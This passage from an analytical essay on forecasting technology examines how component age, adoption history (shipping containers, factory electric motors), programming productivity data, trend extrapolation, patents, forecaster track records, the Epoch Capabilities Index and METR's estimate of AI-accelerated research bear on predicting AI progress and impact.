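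They also sorted the Qwen model's solutions by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. A strategy missing from 16 attempts might still appear in a thousand, so this doesn't establish that training created anything new. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with a fixed set of strategies, changing the odds of existing strategies is enough to produce both patterns. Their evidence fits the reweighting view but can't rule out that training created new strategies.

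### Age and the slope of the curve

Putting dates beside the methods shows how little age reveals about returns to scale.

| Method | First appeared | What happens as compute grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | Its lead over an ordinary Transformer grows |
| LSTM | 1997 | It falls further behind the Transformer |
| Transformer | 2017 | It pulls further ahead of the LSTM |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | Its lead stays small |
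| xLSTM | 2024 | It keeps its lead over the Transformer |
| Strict web-text filtering (DCLM) | 2024 | Its lead turns into a deficit |

Six methods are too few to measure a correlation between a method's age and its return to scale, and researchers studied these because they were already interesting. But the six do show that an old method can have a rising return to scale and a new one a falling return.

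This also weakens the objection that someone would have made an old combination work already. Earlier failures are evidence against a combination only if people tried it at a scale where it could have worked. If an engineer tested mixture-of-experts networks on 1990s computers and gave up, that failure would be little evidence about their value at 10²² operations. Forecasters who count small-scale trials can therefore greatly overestimate *q*, the chance that somebody would have found a workable combination by now.

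A forecaster can do better than rely on a date or a single test by asking for results at several sizes, with every method equally well tuned, and comparing the slopes. In 2017 such a comparison between LSTMs and Transformers would have needed little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors of a type that went on sale that year. The slopes would have clearly favoured the Transformer, but extending them to 2023 would still have given a range from hundreds to tens of thousands.

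## Adoption data and the gap between capability and impact

A forecaster can use scaling curves to estimate how well a larger model will perform on a test. Forecasting the model's impact also means asking who will use it, for what, and what they must change first. For example, the shipping container's performance jumped within three years, but its effect on trade took far longer to build up.

### A box and a crane

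On April 26, 1956, a converted wartime tanker called the *Ideal-X* carried 58 metal boxes from Newark to Houston. Malcom McLean, the trucking entrepreneur behind the voyage, wanted to move goods from factory to customer without anyone unpacking them on the way. Railway companies in America, Britain and France had tried sealed boxes before the Second World War, but they had no suitable cranes, and dockworkers' unions resisted the change.

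Dockers at the time moved barrels, sacks and crates piece by piece, and a ship often spent two-thirds of its working time in port. The first purpose-built container crane went into service in January 1959. It lifted a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times the average for a gang of dockers.

Containers entered international trade only in 1966, because a fast crane in one port is of little use if the next port has none. Shipping companies had chosen box sizes to suit their own cargo until the International Standards Organization set common sizes in 1964 and rules for strength and lifting in 1965. New York and London hesitated to spend money on an uncertain technology, so shipping lines often installed their own cranes in small, little-known harbours. Dockworkers had to accept that ports would need far fewer of them. On the American West Coast, their union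 agreed to the machines in 1960 in return for payments into a fund for its members.

After that, containers spread quickly. In Britain their share of suitable cargo rose from about 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973. Each country that adopted containers could trade by container with every country already equipped, so the number of possible pairs grew from 10 among 5 countries in 1966 to 435 among 30 countries in 1970 and 7,381 among 122 countries in 1983.

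In *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015) used this staggered spread to measure the effect of containers on trade among 157 countries from 1962 to 1990. They counted a pair of countries as containerised once both had handled containers at a port or rail terminal. They compared trade growth in about 500 product categories between containerised pairs and other pairs, controlling for trade agreements and for anything that affected all of one country's trade, or all trade in one product, in a given period.

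Among 22 industrial countries, containerised country pairs traded about 2.7 times as much after five years as they otherwise would have, 6.2 times as much after ten, and 13.4 times as much after fifteen. The fifteen-year increase was 1,240%, compared with 68% for a free trade agreement measured the same way. Across all 157 countries, containerisation increased trade by 900%.

These numbers are probably much too high as estimates of the container's effect on trade. World trade grew only about sevenfold between the early 1960s and 1990, from all causes. The two figures can both be right, because the estimate weights tiny and huge product flows equally, and tiny flows multiply easily. More seriously, countries didn't adopt containers at random. In the 157-country sample, trade was already growing faster between pairs of countries that were about to adopt.

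Bernhofen and colleagues made a second comparison, using a list German engineers compiled in 1968 of products that fitted in a container. Between industrial countries that had both adopted containers, trade in those products grew 17% more over the first five years than trade in products that didn't fit. This is better evidence that containers caused the growth, but it leaves out any gains that better ports and railways brought to all goods. Changing the list to reflect how Americans shipped each product in 2003 raised the figure to 85% after ten years. The 17% is best read as a rough floor and the 1,240% as a rough ceiling.

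Experts at the time got even the direction of some effects wrong. The Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz predicted in the late 1950s that containers would help New York's factories by letting them ship to the South more cheaply. He didn't consider that cheap shipping might move much of American manufacturing elsewhere. According to the historian Marc Levinson, whom Bernhofen and colleagues quote, researchers in the 1960s repeatedly assumed that trade would follow its existing trend while cargo gradually shifted into containers.

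### Electric motors in old factories

The container was an old idea, but the electric motor was a new technology in the 1880s, and its impact took even longer to appear. The economic historian Paul David made this case famous in 1990 by comparing the electric dynamo with the computer, which had also done little for productivity by then.

According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors were driving factory machines by the early 1880s but supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900. Devine (1983) calculated that their share had reached about 78% by 1929, some 45 years after factories first used them.

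The delay was mostly due to the factories themselves. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long steel shaft that powered the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often kept the shafts and used each motor to turn one section. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that the larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey plants, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the others. But that usually required a new factory, and it didn't pay to scrap an old one that still worked. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914.

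The effect was rapid once it began. For about thirty years, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to capital and labour inputs. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, or 76% over the decade. At 1% a year the same gain would have taken 57 years, so the decade brought at least 47 extra years of progress at the old rate. Because the gain was spread over ten years, it was a change in the growth rate rather than a discontinuity.

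Electricity wasn't the only cause. Immigration from Europe had collapsed, real hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and investment was booming. Still, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Will Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) adds evidence from individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that didn't, and Damron points to finance and infrastructure to explain why many didn't electrify.

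The container's components and the motor's were of very different ages, but the impact of both was delayed for years until other things changed. A long delay didn't guarantee that the impact would be gradual.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AI's impact will be gradual starts from delays like these. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because new methods have to become products, and people and organisations then have to learn to use them.

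Narayanan's slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps people | Making a capable model reliable enough to use |
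| Diffusion: early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety concerns |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Radiology is one of Narayanan's examples. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Employment projections still show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doesn't attribute this to any known skill at which radiologists beat AI.

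This argument does not depend on the age of AI's techniques, since the same limits would apply to a model built entirely from new methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the limits to hold even if AI systems start improving themselves, because many of them lie outside those systems. A forecaster can therefore accept their whole account of diffusion and still reject the claim that old techniques can produce little further progress.

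*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) also doubts that anyone can forecast AI's social effects in detail. It cites Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of what AI would look like by 2026. It calls his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but says those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded.

### Has AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

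One objection is that people have taken up AI unusually quickly. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT launched, 40% of American adults were using generative AI. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer was expensive, while a chatbot is cheap or free, and that most people used AI only occasionally. AI use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, with an estimated labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the gain by the share of hours shows that the estimate assumes AI makes people about 25% more productive while they use it.

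*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) responds that smartphones, search engines and social media are better comparisons, all of which took off within years. It adds that a survey of adults misses AI that businesses run inside their own software. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that hours of use were high in 2024. The paper also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Adoption data can't settle the deeper disagreement, which is about whether a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one.

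The 2024 figures are out of date because they predate February 2025, when GitHub, the main website where programmers share code, launched the first widely used coding agent. An agent can write and edit code on its own instead of only suggesting it. A 2025 Google report put AI adoption among people who build software at 90%, and in 2026 more than 70% of developers reported using AI every day. By early 2026, more than 5% of new commits (saved sets of changes) in GitHub's public projects carried the mark of a single agent, Claude Code. Adoption is probably most advanced in programming, so these numbers are weak evidence about hospitals or law firms.

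A different objection is that AI could speed up its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff, or check its own output. This is separate from AI speeding up AI research, which would produce better models but not necessarily make companies adopt them faster. The best evidence so far comes from programming, where researchers have tracked AI's effects from writing code to the finished product.

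### Programmers write more and ship a little more

In June 2025 a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. It measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase, but the rise took ten months.

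Little changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI. The total effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.09 times, because AI may also have caused some or all of the shared changes. Even the lower figure is uncertain, since developers chose when to start and how much to use AI.

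Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the gain was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Electric motors similarly brought little gain at first in factories built for steam. However, the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, which may explain some of the difference.

The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company made up the difference mostly with AI. Automated reviews went from covering 19% of pull requests to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but that is a crude test of quality. In this case, AI supplied part of the extra reviewing that its own use required, within months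 and without a new building.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also looked at finished products. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the year before. Their combined estimates cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

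| Stage of work | Output after adopting all three, as a multiple of before |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180%, while releases rose 30%. These totals are sums of separate estimates, partly from different groups of developers, so they don't describe any one developer's experience.

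Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They fitted it to the autocomplete results, which gave an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (extra code is a poor replacement for human effort) and a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage's output. If human effort stays the same, a standard production function with those values gives:

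*G* = (0.75 × *g*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here *g* is the factor by which the earlier stage's output grows, and *G* is the factor for the next stage. However large *g* becomes, *G* can't exceed 1.59. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Applied five times, from lines of code to releases, the formula predicts 9.1% more releases, close to the 10.2% that Demirer and colleagues measured. Even with unlimited free code, it predicts only 9.5%.

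That limit holds only while people do all the later stages at their old speed. Agents already exceed the formula's prediction because they do some of the later work, such as opening pull requests. If AI took over the remaining human stages, the limit would disappear, and automating the last stage could raise output far more than automating the first. The model is simple and its numbers come from one tool, but it shows how steady progress in AI could produce small gains for years and then a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the last stages, such as winning customers' trust, are the ones AI is least able to take over.

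Developers are releasing more apps, but total use of new apps has not yet risen. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues measured total use of new apps in their first three months on three app stores and found no increase on any of them. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find them.

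### Telling gradual impact from sudden impact

The same total effect can arrive gradually or suddenly. Suppose AI is eventually used in half of all work hours and makes people 50% more productive during those hours, which raises output per hour by 25%. Over 20 years, that adds about 1.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which economists could struggle to separate from other causes. Over three years, it adds about 7.7 percentage points a year, more than the rate at which American manufacturing productivity grew in the 1920s.

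Some measures should move differently in the two cases:

| Measure | If impact is gradual | If impact is sudden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work hours spent using AI | Rises by a point or two a year | Rises by tens of points in a few years |
| Gains in old code and established firms | Stay well below gains in new ones | Catch up within a year or two |
| Finished products compared with early-stage output | The gap stays wide | The gap closes as AI takes over later stages |
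| Use of new products | Stays flat while their number grows | Grows along with their number |
| Productivity growth by industry | Picks up in a few industries | Picks up in most industries at once |

The table omits the number of people who have tried AI because it could be high under either view. It also omits benchmark scores because Narayanan and Kapoor already expect those to rise ahead of impact. Forecasters would also need to write down thresholds and dates beforehand, or almost any mixture of results could support either view.

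Productivity figures are the last to change, so a flat record is weak evidence that they will stay flat. In 1919 electric motors supplied just over half of American factory power, yet productivity had hardly grown for three decades. A forecaster who looked only at that record would have expected productivity to stay flat, and would have missed the new single-storey factories with a motor on every machine. The equivalent today would be companies that reorganise their work around AI, as the company that He and colleagues studied began to do with code review.

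## Tests of the indicators forecasters could use instead

Researchers have tested extending a trend more thoroughly than any other forecasting method and have a fair idea of how far ahead it works, though it would have failed badly for American factories in 1919. They have also tested patents and the judgment of experts and crowds, but the newest indicators, built for AI, have hardly any track record yet.

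### Extending a trend

Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies. They tested forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to a past year and comparing its forecasts with the costs that followed.

A study compared six rules for forecasting the cost of a technology. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft factories. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two nearly tied because production tends to grow exponentially, so the doublings come at regular intervals.

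Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, asked how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *y*ₜ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the log of the cost, *μ* is the drift (the average yearly change) and *n* is a random shock. Next year's change starts from wherever this year's shock left the cost, so nothing pulls it back to an old trend line. A forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and projects it *τ* years ahead. If the shocks have standard deviation *K* and are independent, the variance of the forecast error is:

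*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term comes from accumulated shocks. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect on the forecast grows in proportion to the horizon and eventually dominates. Suppose a cost falls by about 10% a year, roughly as the cost of solar panels has, with *K* = 0.15 and 30 years of data.

| Years ahead | Forecast cost (today = 100) | Range holding about two-thirds of outcomes |
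| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 78 to 105 |
| 5 | 61 | 42 to 87 |
| 10 | 37 | 21 to 64 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 to 32 |

Real shocks aren't independent, since a good year tends to follow a good year. Farmer and Lafond estimate that this correlation widens forecast errors at long horizons by about 40%. After they allowed for it, the errors for 53 technologies fell on nearly the same curve. A forecaster can therefore put a reasonable margin of error on a forecast for a technology nobody has studied closely, if it has a cost record.

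The method is of little use for predicting sudden jumps. In the example above, a ten-year jump would mean an extra fall of 1.0 in the log cost, almost seven times the size of a normal shock. If the shocks follow a bell curve, a jump that large essentially never happens. But AI Impacts found jumps ten times that size about once in every thousand years of trend data. The records differ, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, while cost series usually begin once a product is already on sale.

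A short record also makes a forecast less reliable. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks and found that it has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the cost of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. With three yearly changes instead of 30, the formula gives a ten-year forecast error 1.8 times as large, even if the shocks are no bigger.

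Neither Nagy's group nor Farmer and Lafond used the age of a technology's parts in their forecasts, which worked reasonably well. They didn't test whether adding it would have helped.

### Patents and rates of improvement

Many technologies have no performance record to extrapolate from. Christopher Benson and Christopher Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, looked for a substitute by comparing the known yearly improvement rates of 28 fields with features of each field's patents. The best single measure was the average number of citations a patent received within three years of publication. It had a correlation of 0.76 with the improvement rate, accounting for about 58% of the variation between fields. It also seemed to keep its predictive power for more than ten years.

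Fields whose patents had a later average publication date also tended to improve faster. This recency measure dates a field's own patents rather than the parts they use, so the result doesn't show that technologies built from old parts improve more slowly. Patents on Bitcoin-like ledgers, for example, would score as very recent because hardly any could predate 2008, although most of the ledgers' parts are far older.

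Recency mostly measures growth. A field that has produced 100 patents a year for 40 years has patents with an average age of 20. If a field's patenting has been doubling every five years for a long time, the average age is only about seven. So a forecaster who learns that a field's patents are recent mostly learns that inventors are entering it in growing numbers. They may be speeding up its improvement, or they may have come because it was already improving quickly. Benson and Magee's correlations can't show which, though this may not matter much for forecasting.

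Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2021) extended the approach to 1,757 fields covering 97% of US patents in *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies*. They predicted each field's improvement rate from its centrality, which is roughly how often its patents lie on the chains of citations that connect earlier inventions to later ones. The predicted rates ranged from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% a year for a group of networked information systems. More than 80% of the fields had predicted rates below 25% a year.

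Only about 30 technologies have measured rates to check against, so nearly all of these predictions are untested. They also depend on patents, and much of the important work on language models was published as papers and code instead.

### Experts and crowds

In the summer of 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid competitive forecasters to predict AI benchmark scores. One benchmark, MATH, has problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best model then solved about 7% of them. The other well-known benchmark, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Steinhardt published the first results a year later.

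The forecasters had expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, so the gain was more than seven times what they expected. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. But progress was slightly slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

The MATH benchmark provides some evidence against the argument from old parts. The record went to Google's Minerva, a large Transformer that Google had trained further on mathematical text. It wrote out its working many times and gave the most common answer. All of these techniques had already been published. The crowd had forecast a score just over 50% for June 2025, and Minerva reached that score three years early. Three years is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it is a very large error for a one-year forecast.

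A larger test came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the questions that had come due. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

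| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better, though not well. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and AI systems reached it in July 2025. One surprise in language models would move all four results, so they count as fewer than four independent misses. Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen, so they don't underrate every technology.

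Shorter-term forecasts have gone better. People who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025 were mostly close on benchmark scores for the end of that year, but they predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue.

In 2026, forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI, depending on the measure. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that self-improvement will lead to runaway AI progress, acknowledged in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, an essay against extrapolating one well-known AI trend, now includes a 2026 note from its writer: "It looks like I was wrong!" But Naam has since argued that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate how well AI does in real work. His figures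 appear below, with the evidence on AI research.

Nobody can score the longest-range forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under researchers' direction, points out that the field has no resolved forecasts of human-level AI on which to calibrate. It cites large surveys of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart. A change of that size in one year is a good reason to put wide error bars on either date.

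### The Epoch index and saturated tests

Sarma and colleagues say that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, is an extreme example. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's report that month, "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

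That record is misleading as a trend. Scores rose by about 6.6 points a month, and another year at that rate would bring them to an impossible 177%. They are now near the maximum, so the line will be flat from now on, which could look like stagnation even if models keep improving. The steep rise is misleading too, because the problems were all about equally hard. A steadily improving model will fail nearly all of them and then, soon after, solve nearly all of them.

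Small score differences near the ceiling can also correspond to large differences in ability. Test designers often assume that the chance of a right answer is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the solver's ability minus the problem's difficulty. Under that assumption, going from 97.6% to 99% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 71%. Tier 4 had only 50 problems at launch, so each problem is worth at least two points, and one faulty problem could mask the entire 1.4-point difference.

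Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is meant to get around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Older benchmarks distinguish among weaker models and newer ones among stronger models, and models tested on both link the two sets. The frontier score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

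Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored 174, against a previous record of 169 by GPT-6 Astra. The size of that step in years is easy to work out:

(174 − 169) / 14 = 0.36 years, or a little over four months

AI Impacts' method would then subtract the time since Astra came out, which makes the jump even smaller. To be ten years ahead of the trend, a model would have to gain 140 points at once. In Globaia's copy of the Epoch data, the gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5.2 is 52 points.

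The four-month estimate is uncertain. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 166, which would make the step about seven months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for one older model, o1-mini, runs from 133 to 138, which is as wide as the step from 169 to 174. Bogaart and colleagues noted that Fable 5.2 was above the recent trend, but called its score "just one data point".

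The index is better evidence of a growth-rate change. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it says scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems probably caused most of the acceleration. Its basic method dates from 1992, so a forecaster going by the age of the components would have had no reason to expect the change.

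The index's points come from a statistical model, so a step from 160 to 170 is not necessarily as large in practice as one from 130 to 140. The index also inherits its benchmarks' bias toward questions with checkable answers. Epoch AI has warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A trend can steepen if the technology helps to improve itself. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes this as one of five signs that AI is leaving the normal pattern of technological change. Another is that scaling formulas abruptly stop predicting performance. The paper does not test these signs.

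METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made the most detailed attempt to measure the feedback. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 people, and saw internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from every developer included, the figure is 1.4. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident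 that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The speed-up surprised people who follow this closely. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

If AI really caused a doubling, researchers must be working very much faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked this out. Cotra is at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument goes like this:

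1. Progress comes from more compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two.
2. Doubling the total to four, with compute still contributing one, means methods must contribute three.
3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute is fixed, tripling the output takes 3², or nine, times as much work.

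Cotra gets about four times with less demanding assumptions, and about ten with an allowance for the easiest discoveries being made first. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. These figures are at least consistent, but Cotra's come from a simple model and the staff's from impressions of their own speed, which are often wrong.

Readers can't check the rest because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could speed up its competitors. METR took no payment and disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers still mostly have to take its word for the 80% figure.

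In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argued that benchmark scores come from problems a computer can mark as right or wrong, the same kind that recent training rewards models for solving. Research also requires choosing a question and knowing when to give up on an approach. He cited a study in which AI agents tackled the questions of unpublished human papers. The agents could build the experiments, but they kept pursuing approaches that were obviously failing. This is a fair limit on METR's claim, though METR had limited it in much the same way, to "well-specified tasks". Salvaggio also wrote that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, which is hard to reconcile with METR's account of taking no money.

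Naam made a more quantitative objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Forecasters often convert Epoch scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. One such conversion gives the best models of September 1, 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam compared this with data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff's requests to AI turn out. Those data imply real horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the converted figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

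That enormous gap should worry anyone who reads benchmark trends as forecasts of useful work, but a horizon of 12 minutes could still be doubling quickly. The evidence that bears on METR's claim is Naam's statement that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. He had almost no comparable data from Anthropic, which he criticised for the redactions, so his evidence doesn't contradict METR's estimate for that company, though it does make a general doubling less likely. In September he had argued that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

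*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments by a pseudonymous writer, offers a simpler explanation for the doubling. OpenAI's scores sped up about twofold in 2024, when it began training reasoning models at scale, and nobody credited AI assistance for that. Anthropic's scores show one similar break about a year later, perhaps because it got the same gain from the same training methods. This fits METR's finding that the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 times when all developers are included. It fits less well with METR's judgment that AI now causes most of the acceleration, but the evidence for that judgment is mostly redacted.

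If Anthropic was catching up, its pace in 2027 should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did. If AI is doing the work, the pace should keep rising as models improve. The public can check this on Epoch AI's index without the redacted material, though the benchmarks may not stay useful long enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

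A doubled pace is a change in growth rate, not a discontinuity. After one year at double speed, Anthropic would be one year ahead of its old trend, and it would take ten such years to get ten years ahead. If the speed doubled again every year, Anthropic would be one year ahead after the first year, four after the second and eleven after the third.

### Language models in January 2023

January 2023 is a good month for comparing the indicators. ChatGPT was two months old, LeCun had just described its techniques as not particularly innovative, and GPT-4 would be released two months later. The right-hand column of the table uses what people have learned since.

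| Indicator | What it pointed to in January 2023 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component age | Parts from 10 months to 36 years old, depending on how one divides the system | Fast, sustained gains |
| Past rate of large jumps | About 0.1% a year for a typical technology | No such jump on the Epoch index |
| Trend in training compute | About 45 times GPT-3's by March 2023 | GPT-4 probably used about 65 times |
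| Scaling laws | Lower loss with more compute | Loss kept falling, and abilities rose with it |
| Patent improvement rates | Computing and software among the fastest fields | True, but no help with language models in particular |
| Expert and crowd forecasts | 2% to 9% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| Early adoption | Over 100 million visitors in two months | Wide use, but at most 3.5% of American work hours by August 2024 |
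| AI speeding up AI research | No measurements | An estimated doubling at one company by late 2026 |

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that the compute used to train notable models was doubling about every six months. Extending that trend from GPT-3's release in mid-2020 to GPT-4's in March 2023 gives five and a half doublings, or a 45-fold increase, to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's compute, but outside estimates put it at around 2 × 10²⁵, so the forecast was very good. However, the paper also fitted a separate trend for the very largest models, with a doubling time of ten months, and a forecast based on it would have been about seven times too low. Nothing known in January 2023 clearly favoured one trend over the other.

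A compute forecast also predicts only an input. If the Epoch index had existed when GPT-4 came out, extending GPT-4's score of 122 at the old pace of 8 points a year would have given about 151 for November 2026, roughly the level of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The actual figure was 174. The forecast would have been too low by almost three years of progress at the old pace, because the pace nearly doubled in 2024 and trend extrapolation cannot anticipate such a change.

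Component age did worst at predicting the size of gains, its intended use. A forecaster who expected small gains because the parts were old would have missed everything from GPT-4 onward. The same reasoning would have correctly predicted no sudden jump in measured performance, since nothing on the index has come close to a ten-year jump. But the low rate of past jumps supports that prediction for any technology, old or new, so the age of the parts added nothing.

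Experts and crowds had the least excuse for their poor forecasts, because they could revise their tournament answers until October 2022, more than three months after Minerva scored nearly 38 points above the one-year forecast for MATH. The superforecasters still gave AI only about a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025.
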